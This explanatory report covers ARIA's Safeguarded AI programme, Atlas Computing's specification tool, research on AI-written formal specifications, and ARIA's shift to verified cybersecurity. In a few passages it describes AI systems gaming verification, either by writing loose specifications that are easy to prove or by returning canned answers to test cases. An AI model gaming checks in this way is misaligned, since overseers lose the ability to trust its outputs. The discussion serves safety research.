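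ARIA's project at Topos, led by David Jaz Myers, uses double categories to study which facts about a system's parts are enough to guarantee something about the whole. A double category has two sorts of arrow between its objects, where an ordinary category has one. In Myers's approach, arrows of one sort wire systems together, and arrows of the other sort relate one system to another, for example a detailed model to a simpler one that stands in for it. The theory also has squares, with two arrows of each sort as their sides, which express that the two sorts fit together. If engineers simplify each part correctly and then wire the simplified parts together, the result should be a correct simplification of the whole. The seL4 team proved a relation of this kind, but only for one kernel.

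In April 2026 Myers and Capucci, the independent researcher with his own ARIA project, published *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, which bears directly on the problem of the two towns and is also on Ammann's reading list. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, rather like energy, that keeps falling as a system runs, which shows that the system settles down. For the towns it can be the larger of the two case counts. If travel adds 0.3 times the other town's cases, next week's count in either town is at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 times the larger count this week, so the larger count falls by at least a fifth every week.

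Assume-guarantee reasoning lets each town prove its half alone. One town's health office assumes that neither town has more than N cases this week, and guarantees that its own town will have at most 0.8N next week. The other office does the same. Each guarantee depends only on the week before, so the argument holds by induction and is not circular. At 0.6, each office can guarantee only 1.1N, and the proof correctly fails.

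Real controllers are far more complicated, and finding a suitable function for a neural network that helps run a grid may take a lot of searching. Checking a function takes much less work than finding one, as with proofs, and ARIA is relying on AI systems to do the searching.

It is less clear how useful the general theory will be. Ammann compares its most ambitious version to the relational model that Edgar Codd published in 1970, the foundation of SQL databases. The first commercial SQL database went on sale nine years later, in 1979, but Safeguarded AI will have run for about three and a half years when it ends in late 2027. Topos could do what ARIA paid it for and still have little that anyone outside the programme can use by then.

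### ALTER: learning with uncertain odds

Vanessa Kosoy led ALTER's project, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". She has worked for years on a research agenda of the same name, whose goal is to describe capable AI agents precisely enough to prove things about them.

Learning theory studies how quickly a learner improves with experience. A common measure is regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by following the best strategy from the start. Suppose a learner's regret is never more than the square root of the number of decisions it has made. Its regret is then at most 10 after 100 decisions, or 0.1 per decision, and at most 100 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 per decision. This limit holds even if the learner starts with an incorrect picture of the world.

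For its programme, ARIA wanted languages that could handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where a modeller can put a probability on each outcome, and Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller can't. Kosoy and her collaborators had already developed infra-Bayesianism, an approach to Knightian uncertainty in which the agent keeps a set of probability distributions instead of just one and judges each plan by its worst expected result over the set.

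The way a safety proof handles uncertain probabilities can decide whether a plan passes. Suppose the specification for an electricity grid allows a blackout on at most 0.1% of days. A plan causes a blackout only when demand surges, and then in 1.5% of cases. The modellers believe that demand surges on between 2% and 10% of days, but have no good reason to prefer any figure in that range. If they use the middle figure, 6%, the risk of a blackout is 0.09% and the plan passes. If they use 10%, the risk is 0.15% and the plan fails. A verifier that must never approve an unsafe plan has to use the 10% figure and reject the plan.

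Such a verifier may reject nearly everything if the range is wide. Regret bounds have a different problem, because they usually assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. If a learner tries every option once and one of them destroys a transformer, further learning can't undo the damage. Kosoy's agenda treats such irreversible mistakes as one of its central problems. Her project addressed the original worry about general AI more directly than most of the theory work did, but it was further from anything a tooling team could build within two years.

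GLAIVE's project, led by Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs, was closer to software. It was about categorical programming for composable systems, meaning programming languages that combine programs according to the rules of category theory. An engineer could use such a language to build a program from parts the way a Topos modeller builds a model from parts.

### Closed projects

In June 2026, ARIA's list did not show the status of its projects. By August it showed 15 of the 22 projects as active and seven as closed, including those of ALTER and GLAIVE. ARIA listed no reasons, results or follow-on awards for the closed projects. "Closed" may mean only that a project reached its planned end.

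Small teams fared worse than universities, but not by enough to conclude much. Three of the six projects outside universities had closed, compared with four of the 16 at universities. If seven of the 22 projects had closed at random, at least three of those six would have closed about a quarter of the time.

Closing a project hurts a small group more than it hurts a professor. The professors at Edinburgh and University College London whose projects closed still have their posts, but ALTER had to look for other funding, and SFF gave it nothing in 2026.

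The closures also matter to the teams that were still working. The theory teams were to produce a single, roughly dissertation-length definition of the new languages, and the back-end teams were to write software that implemented it. On ARIA's original timetable, the tooling contracts run until the second half of 2027. Theorists whose contracts have ended may be willing to answer programmers' questions, but ARIA no longer pays them to do so.

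### The tooling teams and the decision after 12 months

ARIA wanted the tooling teams to build a shared store in which thousands of AI agents could work at once on models, specifications and proofs. Existing proof assistants don't offer this. Their users write text files, which the checker then works through. Ammann's thesis describes a database that can reject a statement unless it comes with a valid proof. If an agent added the claim that the larger of the two towns' case counts falls every week, the database would check the proof before saving the claim, and other agents could then rely on it without checking it again. When a proof failed, the software was supposed to return a counterexample or a useful error message, which an agent could use in its next attempt.

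The interface teams were to help people judge whether the specification and the model are right. Their tools would highlight hidden assumptions and odd cases, and show what a system might do under a proposed specification.

ARIA was mainly looking for software development organisations for this work, which was not an obvious opening for the nonprofits. One winner is a company, HASH, which announced in May 2026 that it was leading the interface work for the whole programme. HASH was already a participant, having led a project on pharmaceutical supply chains in which, according to ARIA, its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. It has products, interest from investors, and tools from earlier work that it can adapt. A nonprofit bidding against it would have had to hire most of a software team first.

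The 12-month decision was due in June 2026 for teams that started on time, but as of November 2026 ARIA's programme page did not give the outcome. Several statements suggest that the tooling work as a whole survived. In May 2026, Ammann described it as fully funded, with £18m moved into it from the cancelled machine-learning track. When she became director earlier that year, ARIA said that the contracts, funding and objectives of existing theory and tooling teams would not change. In November it still described the toolkit as something it was building and testing. These statements don't show what happened to any single team, because they would be equally true if ARIA had closed one team's project and given the work to another.

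### Where small groups did better

Small organisations had more success in the part of the programme that dealt with law, ethics and government. Universities lead only two of the six projects on ARIA's list of socio-technical teams. The other four belong to the Institute for Law & AI, the Meaning Alignment Institute, the Centre for Future Generations and the AI & Democracy Foundation. Their subjects include AI systems that follow the law and ways for the public to deliberate about specifications. This success is understandable, because a few lawyers or policy researchers can produce a useful proposal on their own, and think tanks often do the same kind of policy work as universities, whereas most specialists in mathematics are at universities.

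Neither Atlas Computing nor the Beneficial AI Foundation is among the 22 theory teams or the six socio-technical teams. Atlas doesn't list ARIA among its largest contributors, and no ARIA contract with Atlas is publicly known. The team lists include only winners, so they don't show whether Atlas applied. Its absence fits Miyazono's 2024 plan to complement Dalrymple's programme from outside. It also left Atlas, unlike Topos and ALTER, without a public contract to supplement its donations when SFF gave it nothing in 2025.

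## Turning plain language into formal specifications, 2025

Two other funders supported Atlas in 2025. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave it $300,000 for a tool to help people write and check formal specifications. Open Philanthropy, which advised Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna on their giving, recommended $100,000 for exploration and project proposals.

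The tool was meant for the gap that the sorting example exposed, between what a specification requires and what people want.

### What the grants paid for

The idea came from a roadmap that Atlas and Topos wrote in 2024. Shaowei Lin, who worked on it at Topos, presented it that May. *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis* (Lin, 2024) made much the same case for helping defenders as Atlas's paper for policymakers. Lin preferred building a program in steps that each keep it correct to having a language model write it token by token. Miyazono quietly released the full report in July 2024 and gave Topos a contract for Lin and Windham to build prototypes until the end of the year.

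The Schmidt grant continued this work. Schmidt Sciences' grantee page, *Evan Miyazono*, describes an AI tool for "generating, reviewing, and validating" specifications for computer code. The tool would also help test AI systems that write code. Miyazono told supporters that the prototype would start with plain-language descriptions of cryptography, and that he hoped to try the same framework on other kinds of policy later.

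Cryptography was a sensible place to start because its standards are public and unusually exact, they often include sample inputs and outputs, and a small error in the code can expose a lot of data.

The ten-month grant came to about $30,000 a month, enough for one or two experienced engineers but not for a software team. Atlas hired Jason Gross, a specialist in formal methods, for the whole period, but by mid-April 2025, less than three months after Schmidt's first payment, he had left to pursue more ambitious autoformalization projects, with Atlas's encouragement. Miyazono then brought in Alexandre Rademaker and Lin part-time to work on the tool and called it the "Formal Spec IDE", after the programs developers use to write and test code. The Beneficial AI Foundation joined as a partner. Atlas would make sure that specifications were right, and the foundation would work on proving that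 code met them.

Atlas shared part of its proposal and a four-slide explanation, and it wrote monthly progress updates for Schmidt Sciences. It also told supporters to expect demonstrations on its blog and GitHub page. But Miyazono did not mention the tool in his November 2025 letter to supporters, when the grant had about a month left, or in the next one, in February 2026. Supporters could not learn from those letters how often the tool's specifications were right or whether anyone outside Atlas was using it.

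The second grant, in May 2025, paid Atlas Computing to explore several topics in technical AI safety and write concrete proposals that a funder might later support, with no software to deliver. Open Philanthropy classed it as capacity building, its label for money that helps people and organisations in a field get started. By November Atlas had published a list of problems that new organisations could take on. The list fits the grant's purpose, but Miyazono did not say which money had paid for it.

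Atlas Computing's public accounts from April 2026 list Schmidt Sciences as the third-largest contributor. They do not list Open Philanthropy among the largest contributors, although $100,000 would have put it sixth. Open Philanthropy's money may have come through a donor-advised fund, perhaps as part of the $360,000 listed under the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, or it may have gone into a different account.

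### From a sentence to a specification

These tools work in a loop. They read the prose, propose formal statements, check that the statements are well formed, test them against examples, get a person's input on important choices, and revise. A very small example is enough to show what each step contributes.

Suppose a standard tells programmers to "add a and b modulo 17". Arithmetic modulo 17 works like a clock with 17 hours, where the hour after 16 is 0. If a is 9 and b is 12, the sum is 21, which is 17 + 4, so the answer is 4. Real cryptography uses larger numbers, such as 3,329 in ML-KEM, a standard designed to resist quantum computers.

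The AI system first picks out the two inputs in the sentence, a and b, and the one result, which it can call r. It should also notice that the sentence sets no limits on a, b or r.

Next it proposes several formal statements. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications*, from a US company that specialises in formal methods, imagines an AI assistant that offers a designer candidates like these and keeps track of the choices between them. Three reasonable candidates are:

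- A: r is congruent to a + b modulo 17, meaning that both leave the same remainder when divided by 17.
- B: r is congruent to a + b modulo 17, and r < 17.
- C: 17 divides r − (a + b).

The proof assistant then type-checks the three candidates, confirming that every name has a definition and that no statement does something meaningless, such as dividing a list by a number. All three pass. In a textbook, A and C would mean the same thing.

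Testing shows that they differ. The table gives the results for a = 9 and b = 12, assuming the statements use Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0.

| Result r | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 5 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| 21 | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| 22 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 38 | accepts | rejects | accepts |

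Candidate C is badly broken because it accepts every result from 0 to 21. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 5 − 21 evaluates to 0, which is divisible by 17. Almost any test with a wrong answer would reveal the error.

The fault in A is easier to miss. A accepts the right answer, 4, and rejects most wrong ones, including 5 and 22, but it also accepts 21, the plain sum that a program returns if the programmer forgets to reduce it. Of the 100 wrong answers between 0 and 100, A accepts only 21, 38, 55, 72 and 89. A tester who tried ten wrong answers at random would have about a 40% chance of hitting one of those five, but one who considered common programming mistakes would try 21 first.

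The tool can look for a result on which the surviving candidates disagree, such as 21 for inputs 9 and 12, and ask a person whether it is acceptable. It normally isn't acceptable as a final result, because other software may compare results digit by digit and treat 4 and 21 as different numbers. But fast cryptographic code sometimes postpones the reduction until after several additions, and then 21 is fine as an intermediate value. The words "modulo 17" fit either case. If the person wants a final result, the missing condition is r < 17, and B is right.

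Miyazono had asked for better ways to pose such questions. In a talk summary on a Foresight Institute event page, he said he wanted a good interface for developing specifications, and wondered whether software could sort the states a program can reach into clusters that separate intended from unintended behaviour. In the example, one cluster would contain results from 0 to 16 and the other results of 17 or more, and the tool could show the person one result from each.

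After the person answers, the tool revises the specification and looks for the next gap, which here concerns the inputs. A common program adds a and b, then subtracts 17 once if the sum is 17 or more. This works when both inputs are below 17, because their sum is at most 32. If both are 20, it returns 23, which violates B. The person can either require the program to handle large inputs or add the condition that a and b are below 17. If "a < 17" were mistyped as "a < 0", no natural number would satisfy it, so the specification would require nothing and every program would meet it.

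With both input conditions in place, B accepts exactly one result for each pair of inputs. Any two results it accepts differ by a multiple of 17, and both lie between 0 and 16, so they must be equal.

A proof alone could not have found the missing condition. The program that returns a + b without reducing it meets A, and the proof takes one line, which shows that a + b leaves the same remainder as itself. The proof checker is right to accept it. But the proof connects the program only to A, not to the original sentence, so a better prover would have finished sooner without finding the missing condition.

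A prover can help if someone instead asks it to prove that A allows only one result. It would fail and could return 4 and 21 as a counterexample. That would be a useful warning, but a person still has to know whether only one result should be allowed. Sorting a list of numbers has one right answer, while a request for any route between two cities has many.

### How well AI systems write specifications

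Most research on this problem comes from universities and companies. *Intent Formalization* (2026), by Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research, surveys much of it. Lahiri starts from the premise that only the user can say whether a specification is right. In one of his examples, a user asks for a program to "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader would return 1, 2, 3, 4, and another would drop the repeated number altogether and return 1, 3, 4. He calls settling such questions "intent formalization" and translating complete texts "autoformalization", but the methods overlap.

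Because the user cannot check everything, researchers use tests instead. In Lahiri's method, a specification must accept each known pair of input and correct output. The method then changes the output and checks whether the specification rejects the altered pair. The score is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects. The method works even before anyone has written the program. Some specifications contain phrases such as "for every x", which a computer cannot run directly, so Lahiri developed a way to evaluate them symbolically for each test.

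The method caught an error that experts had missed. GPT-4 had written a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for finding the elements that two lists share. It required the result to contain only elements in both lists, without repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet an empty list always satisfies it, just as one satisfied the careless sorting specification. The fix was to require an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. Across the whole evaluation, the automated checks found three mislabelled specifications and two with copy-and-paste inconsistencies.

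Papers in this field use "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts all correct behaviour, while *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls it sound if it accepts only correct behaviour. "Too strict" and "too loose" avoid this ambiguity. Candidate A is too loose, and B would be too strict for an engineer who wanted to postpone the reduction.

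Lahiri also collected results on whether specifications help in practice. In one experiment, language models read descriptions of Java functions and wrote assertions about their outputs. Researchers tried these assertions on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large projects. The assertions caught about one bug in eight, including some that an older tool for inferring such conditions had missed. In another experiment, Microsoft researchers gave 15 professional developers a system called TiCoder, which finds inputs on which several AI-written programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. If the program should find the elements two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep repeats. The developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and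 40% without it.

These numbers are encouraging, but they come from small or artificial settings. The TiCoder study had few participants and used short benchmark problems. It measured whether people could judge code, which is related to but different from whether a specification is complete. Most of the papers date from 2024 and used models such as GPT-4, so they probably understate what current systems can do.

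The strongest result in the survey comes from a narrower domain. A system called 3DGen turned the prose of internet standards into formal descriptions of data formats, and a verified tool used these to generate verified programs for reading 20 standard formats. The result is strong partly because format descriptions have a limited vocabulary and can be tested against real data.

Newer work focuses on measuring whether a specification is faithful, meaning that it accepts exactly the behaviour that the prose describes. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives AI agents 581 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces and asks for specifications in Verus, a verifier for the Rust language. It judges each specification against four groups of test cases, which check for different kinds of unfaithfulness. Competition problems suit this purpose because, unlike customer requests, they come with many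 tests and with most ambiguities already removed.

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,234 pairs, each made up of a plain-language requirement and a formal statement. Each pair has a label from running the statement, from a proof, or from the benchmark that supplied the pair. Labels taken from a benchmark are only as reliable as that benchmark.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited a benchmark of 161 programming problems in Lean, each with a reference specification that counts as the correct answer. An AI auditor flagged 80 of the 161 references at least once in four runs. Claude, Anthropic's model, then sorted the faults. Hazards of the Lean language, of the sort that broke candidate C, affected 48 problems. Another 21 references misread the problem, ten were too strict or too loose, and four left out special cases. Some problems had two kinds of fault,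 so the counts add up to more than 80.

Some of the 80 may be false alarms, since an AI system did both the flagging and the sorting, and one flag in four runs was enough. Even if half were false alarms, a quarter of the reference answers would be wrong. Wrong reference answers can make scores too low or too high. If the reference answer were candidate A, a model that produced the better specification B would fail an equivalence test, because B rejects 21 and A accepts it. A model that made the same mistake as the reference would pass.

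Another way to check a specification is to translate it back into plain language. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) does this with a language model, then uses models to check whether each clause of the translation matches a clause of the original, and vice versa. This should find a missing requirement, such as a ban on repeats, but it is less likely to find the missing r < 17. Translated back, candidate A reads "r leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 17", and a model could easily treat this as matching "add a and b modulo 17". The system also returns the most likely wrong version next to the most likely right one. In the modular example, putting A beside B would show a reader what the extra condition does.

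AI systems do better when the program already exists, because the model can read what each function does. Galois' tool CNnotator writes formal annotations for C functions as a step towards translating the code into Rust. Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* reports that in tests of the tool, OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, annotated 28 of 31 functions on the first attempt and all but one within three attempts. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o annotated 65% on the first attempt. But if the code contains a mistake, the annotation may accurately describe the mistaken behaviour.

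Researchers also use these methods to make training data. *ATLAS* (2025), which is unrelated to Atlas Computing, turns a problem description, a working solution in a language such as Python, and some tests into a Dafny program with a specification and proof. It yielded about 2,700 verified programs. Another project used Lahiri's two scores to filter specifications and proofs for Rust. The model trained on the remaining data was 3.6 times as accurate at proofs as GPT-4o without such training. Without the filter, loose specifications would be overrepresented among the successes.

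High scores on single functions don't carry over directly to whole systems. If a model gets 95% of specifications right and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all 50 specifications in a modest library are right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At 99% accuracy the chance is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. Someone would still have to check for errors in the specifications of a library that many other programs rely on.

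### Who checks the specification when AI writes the proofs

Miyazono's case for the tool rested on a shortage of specialists. In the February 2025 talk *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, Miyazono (2025) said that verification deserved much wider use but too few people could do it, and that AI might soon fill the gap. AI systems have since taken on much of the proving. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could finish many complex proof steps in Lean on its own, but still needed a human expert to manage the project.

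Some researchers conclude that checking specifications will become the bottleneck. If a project needs nine months of proving and one month of writing and checking specifications, and AI makes the proving a hundred times faster, the project takes a little under 1.1 months, with more than 90% of that time spent on specifications. Without faster specification work, even instant proving would make the project only ten times faster.

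*Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how Microsoft is rewriting parts of SymCrypt, its cryptographic library, in Rust and proving in Lean that the code meets specifications derived from the public standards. AI agents and automatic tools do most of the verification, while people concentrate on reviewing the formalization. Slides from a 2026 workshop, published by the Beneficial AI Foundation, similarly state that AI is good at proving theorems, which leaves people more time for specifications.

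Reviewing specifications can be slow, too. Cryspen, a company that builds verified cryptographic software, warns that some programs have a specification as complex as the code. Reading such a specification instead of the program saves a reviewer little time. Participants in *Specification Engineering*, a 2025 seminar at the German computer-science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, called new ways to validate AI-written specifications crucial because language models come with no guarantee of quality.

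The opposite view is that understanding a vague request is an ordinary skill that AI systems are acquiring. Brooker (2025), a cloud engineer, points out that programmers have always worked from vague and incomplete requirements. They succeed because they know what similar projects needed and ask questions, such as whether a customer's "daily average" is the mean or the median. Without any special tool, a model that knows how cryptographic code works could ask whether the result must be below 17.

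The rise from 65% to 90% in Galois's test was between two models released eight months apart. In the research that Lahiri surveyed, GPT-4 wrote clearly better assertions than GPT-3.5. Software found the errors in specifications that human experts had approved, and an AI system found the faults in the Lean answer key. If people make that many mistakes when they write and check specifications, human review is a low standard for AI to beat.

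The audit of the Lean benchmark suggests how the two views fit together. Of the 80 flagged problems, 48 had faults that come from Lean itself. The intended meaning was clear in those problems, and a more careful model, or a tool that warns about subtraction below zero, should remove nearly all of the faults. Better models would also avoid some of the 21 misreadings. In the remaining cases, like 4 and 21, the words allow two readings. Better AI can find these cases, and even guess the intended reading most of the time, but somebody still has to choose.

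So the bottleneck will probably shrink a lot for ordinary software. A company that wants a booking system can let an AI system guess the specification, see what customers complain about, and fix it. Safety work is harder, for a reason the optimists' evidence doesn't address. Guaranteed safe AI is meant to let people check a system's output without having to trust the system. If that system also writes the specification, it can pass by writing a loose one, as the program that returned a + b passed candidate A. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training that rewards finished proofs will favour specifications that are easy to prove, unless something penalises looseness.

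Using a second AI system as the reviewer helps, but the benefit is limited because the two systems may make the same mistakes. If each of two reviewers misses 10% of bad specifications and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1%. If the second reviewer shares half of the first one's blind spots, both miss at least 5%. Models trained on much the same text could well share that many.

The dispute also mattered to Atlas because it affected how long a tool like its own would be useful. If most faults are translation errors, general coding agents from large companies could overtake a $300,000 prototype within a year or two, making a separate product unnecessary. If the hard part is finding out what people want and letting them check it, an interface designed for that would stay useful for longer, though it would need maintenance well beyond a ten-month grant.

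## ARIA cancels its £18m award to a nonprofit and turns to cybersecurity, 2025 to 2026

ARIA set aside £18m, about 30% of the Safeguarded AI budget, for one nonprofit to train the programme's AI systems. This was the programme's largest planned award, and more than four times what Topos, ALTER and Atlas together had received from SFF by the end of 2025. ARIA cancelled it in autumn 2025 before choosing a winner, and a year later was funding £22m of work on verified security software and hardware.

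### What the winner was to build

The tooling teams were to supply software for writing models, specifications and proofs, and the nonprofit was to supply AI systems that could use it. ARIA expected the nonprofit to take copies of an existing frontier model and train each one further for a different job, rather than train a large model from scratch.

Suppose a company wants an AI system to run a large battery on an electricity grid, charging it when power is cheap and discharging it when demand peaks. The specification allows a blackout on at most 0.1% of days. ARIA's four technical objectives cover four parts of this job:

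- World-modelling: an AI assistant helps engineers write a mathematical model of demand, power lines and breakdowns, in a form they can read and correct.
- Coherent reasoning: the system draws conclusions from the model without contradicting itself. A language model might put the chance of a demand surge at 6% and the chance of a surge together with a line failure at 7%, which is impossible. Exact calculation avoids such mistakes but can take too long, so ARIA suggested neural networks that approximate the calculation or guide an exact search.
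- Safety verification: for each proposed schedule, the system looks for a proof that the risk of a blackout stays below 0.1%, or estimates an upper limit on the risk. It rejects the schedule if the limit is too high.
- Policy training: the team trains the controller that proposes schedules, so that they make money and pass the check. It also needs a backup controller that takes over when a check fails. The backup might simply keep the battery half full, which earns less but is easier to prove safe.

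ARIA wanted to answer the objection that AI with guarantees could never compete on cost, even if safety could be specified. The battery controller therefore had to outperform an ordinary AI agent without guarantees.

The plan also allowed for an AI system too dangerous to use directly, which would work inside a secure enclosure behind the checker.

### Why it had to be a nonprofit

ARIA warned that if the research succeeded, the trained systems could do serious harm in the wrong hands, so it cared about the organisation as much as the research. The winner had to be in the UK and have excellent security and a board whose sole mission was to make sure that decisions about the technology served humanity. Those decisions would include, case by case, whether to publish a result, license a system or release a model's weights.

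ARIA excluded for-profit companies and did not let universities host the work themselves, because it did not expect either to meet these standards. An AI company or a university could still set up an affiliated nonprofit with its own board and legal identity. For universities, ARIA gave the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as examples.

The research would be mostly secret. ARIA said in its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* that the winner should protect even most concrete algorithmic ideas from leaks, and that trade secrets would usually suit its inventions better than patents, though the theory and tooling teams had to publish their work under open licences. ARIA later softened its position and let applicants propose their own rules on intellectual property.

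Applicants could write up to ten pages about the technical plan and up to 40 about the organisation. They had to explain how they would make nonprofit status hard to reverse, replace board members, and stop the technology from passing to a spin-off with other aims. They also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6m from other funders, which is more than SFF has given to any one of Topos, ALTER or Atlas, even counting 2026.

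Over two years, £18m is £750,000 a month, about what SFF's volunteers gave Atlas for its whole first year. The existing small nonprofits were therefore unlikely to win on their own. They could have joined a larger bid or later worked with the winner, and their staff could have taken jobs there.

### From the first call to the cancellation

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | ARIA opened Phase 1, which paid teams to prepare full proposals |
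| 30 April 2025 | Phase 1 closed |
| 25 June 2025 | ARIA opened Phase 2, the competition for the £18m |
| 17 August 2025 | Last day for late Phase 1 proposals, without pay |
| 1 October 2025 | Phase 2 deadline; ARIA cancelled the award at about this time |
| 28 November 2025 | ARIA published its explanation |
| Early 2026 | ARIA dropped the second applications phase, and Ammann became programme director |
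| 20 May 2026 | ARIA opened the cybersecurity call |
| 1 July 2026 | First deadline for the cybersecurity call |
| By late November 2026 | ARIA announced eight projects worth £22m |

In Phase 1, up to five teams were to share £1m, or £200,000 each if ARIA funded all five. Each team would have the equivalent of one or two people working for three and a half months, and could spend some of the money on lawyers and accountants to set up the new organisation. Teams could also meet Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio, the programme's scientific director, at least twice. Late applicants sent a shorter proposal and could win a meeting but no money. Anyone could enter Phase 2, even without taking part in Phase 1.

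Dalrymple gives his account of the cancellation in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not choose nobody for the award. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not considered this, but he quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved it on a call. The interview gives no date, but Dalrymple says applications were close to closing, which suggests late September.

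ARIA had warned in April that it might fund no teams. Even so, applicants had been preparing proposals of 30 to 50 pages. Some had Phase 1 funding for this work, but late applicants and those who went straight to Phase 2 covered the cost themselves. Any team that had secured pledges for its £3.6m stood to lose those too, because they depended on ARIA's award.

ARIA said in June 2025 that it had funded "a handful of teams" in Phase 1. It did not name them then, and its list of funded projects does not include them, so the list does not show whether any team went on to set up the organisation it had designed with public money.

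### Would general AI have done the work anyway?

Dalrymple's main reason was the pace of AI progress. Over the previous year, he said, every new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showed the same. He now expected many of the capabilities that the £18m was meant to fund to arrive soon "by default", because AI companies would develop them for their own reasons.

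The evidence on proofs about software supports him. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which ARIA cites, Bursuc and colleagues gave ordinary language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. In 2026 the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, used general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

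A new organisation would also have risked falling behind general progress in AI, because it could not have started before January 2026 and would then have had to hire. If its special training gave a model a lead equal to eight months of general progress but took a year to develop, ordinary models would be four months ahead by the time it was ready. The team could avoid this only by repeating the training cheaply on each new model. ARIA had anticipated the problem and had asked applicants to predict their results after allowing for general improvements in AI.

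The evidence is thinner for the rest of the plan. Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications, so their results don't show whether AI can help engineers model a power grid. They also don't show whether anyone would train a battery controller together with a backup that has stronger guarantees. AI companies have plenty of reason to make models better at programming and much less reason to work on these problems. If ARIA had kept its focus on physical systems, it would have had a good case for spending part of the £18m on that work.

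Progress at AI companies can supply capabilities, but not an institution with a public mission and strict rules about who may use what. Dalrymple did not address this in the interview. ARIA came closer to addressing it in early 2026, when it said that AI progress had falsified its hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. One nonprofit's secrecy protects people less if attackers can get similar models elsewhere.

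Ammann gave a related reason in the May 2026 thesis. The original plan was intended to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, but she now thought timely agreement less likely. A neutral institution would have been most useful to countries that wanted such an agreement.

ARIA was probably right not to spend £18m on the original technical plan, but it had less reason to stop before reading the proposals. "More likely than not" leaves a real chance that one would have been good enough. ARIA could have read the proposals and still funded nobody. It had scheduled less than seven weeks between the deadline and its answers, and the programme had 27 months left. Some proposals might have described an organisation worth having even if its research plan needed to change. However, Dalrymple thought the work had lost much of its value, and stopping early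 saved reviewers and some applicants further effort.

### Where the money went

ARIA moved the £18m to the theory, tooling and socio-technical work. Ammann's thesis does not give the split. If all of it went to the back-end and interface teams, it would have more than doubled the £14.2m in their original call.

ARIA had designed the toolkit mainly to control physical systems, but now also wanted it to help verify software and hardware and make groups of AI agents easier to audit. Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use it to train their models. A model trained to pass tests can learn to return canned answers for the test cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case. As with Atlas's tool, proofs lose this advantage if the model also writes the specification.

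In early 2026 ARIA also shifted the applications part of the programme to cybersecurity. Its first-phase teams had been studying physical systems such as supply chains, and ARIA had planned to choose two to four areas in July 2026 and fund deployable products in them. It dropped this second phase but let existing projects run to their scheduled end, and it considered extending a few of the best.

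Dalrymple then became a technical adviser and Ammann replaced him as director. ARIA said she had already been running the programme alongside him, so the change of director did not bring a different plan. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, DARPA's test of verified vehicle software. Her background may have helped the case for cybersecurity, but Dalrymple had proposed it before she started. In the November interview, his leading idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet.

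ARIA budgeted £20m for the cybersecurity call and planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build verified software and one red team to attack it. By late November 2026 it had announced eight projects worth £22m. According to ARIA's programme page, the projects' targets include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The page does not name the teams, so it doesn't show how many are nonprofits.

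ARIA invited nonprofits, companies and universities to apply, but it reserved no funding for nonprofits. In 2025, only a nonprofit could have received the £18m.

### Eight weeks to build, attack and choose again

Ammann explained the new direction in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published in SoTA Letters. Like Atlas's 2024 paper for policymakers, it begins with the advantage attackers have while defenders are still installing fixes. By 2026 there was more evidence of the threat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. A later model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Ammann argued that proofs could rule out whole classes of flaw at once.

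Proofs can do this only for attacks that exploit the behaviour of code. ARIA excluded phishing, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers' software, and physical attacks on hardware. It estimated that the attacks within its scope cause 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect verified software would not prevent most of the cost.

Each sprint lasts eight weeks. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, the red team attacks it for a week, and the blue team then reviews the results and agrees on its next target with ARIA. The short cycle is meant to keep the targets close to the limit of what AI can do. A team might start with the part of a remote-login server that handles connections from strangers, and later aim for a complete replacement server.

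One of ARIA's examples shows what the red team is for. WireGuard is a protocol for encrypted connections between computers, and many organisations use a separate program, the control plane, to decide which devices may connect. Suppose a hospital laptop is stolen and an administrator revokes its access. The blue team could prove that the control plane never again includes the laptop in any list of permitted devices it computes.

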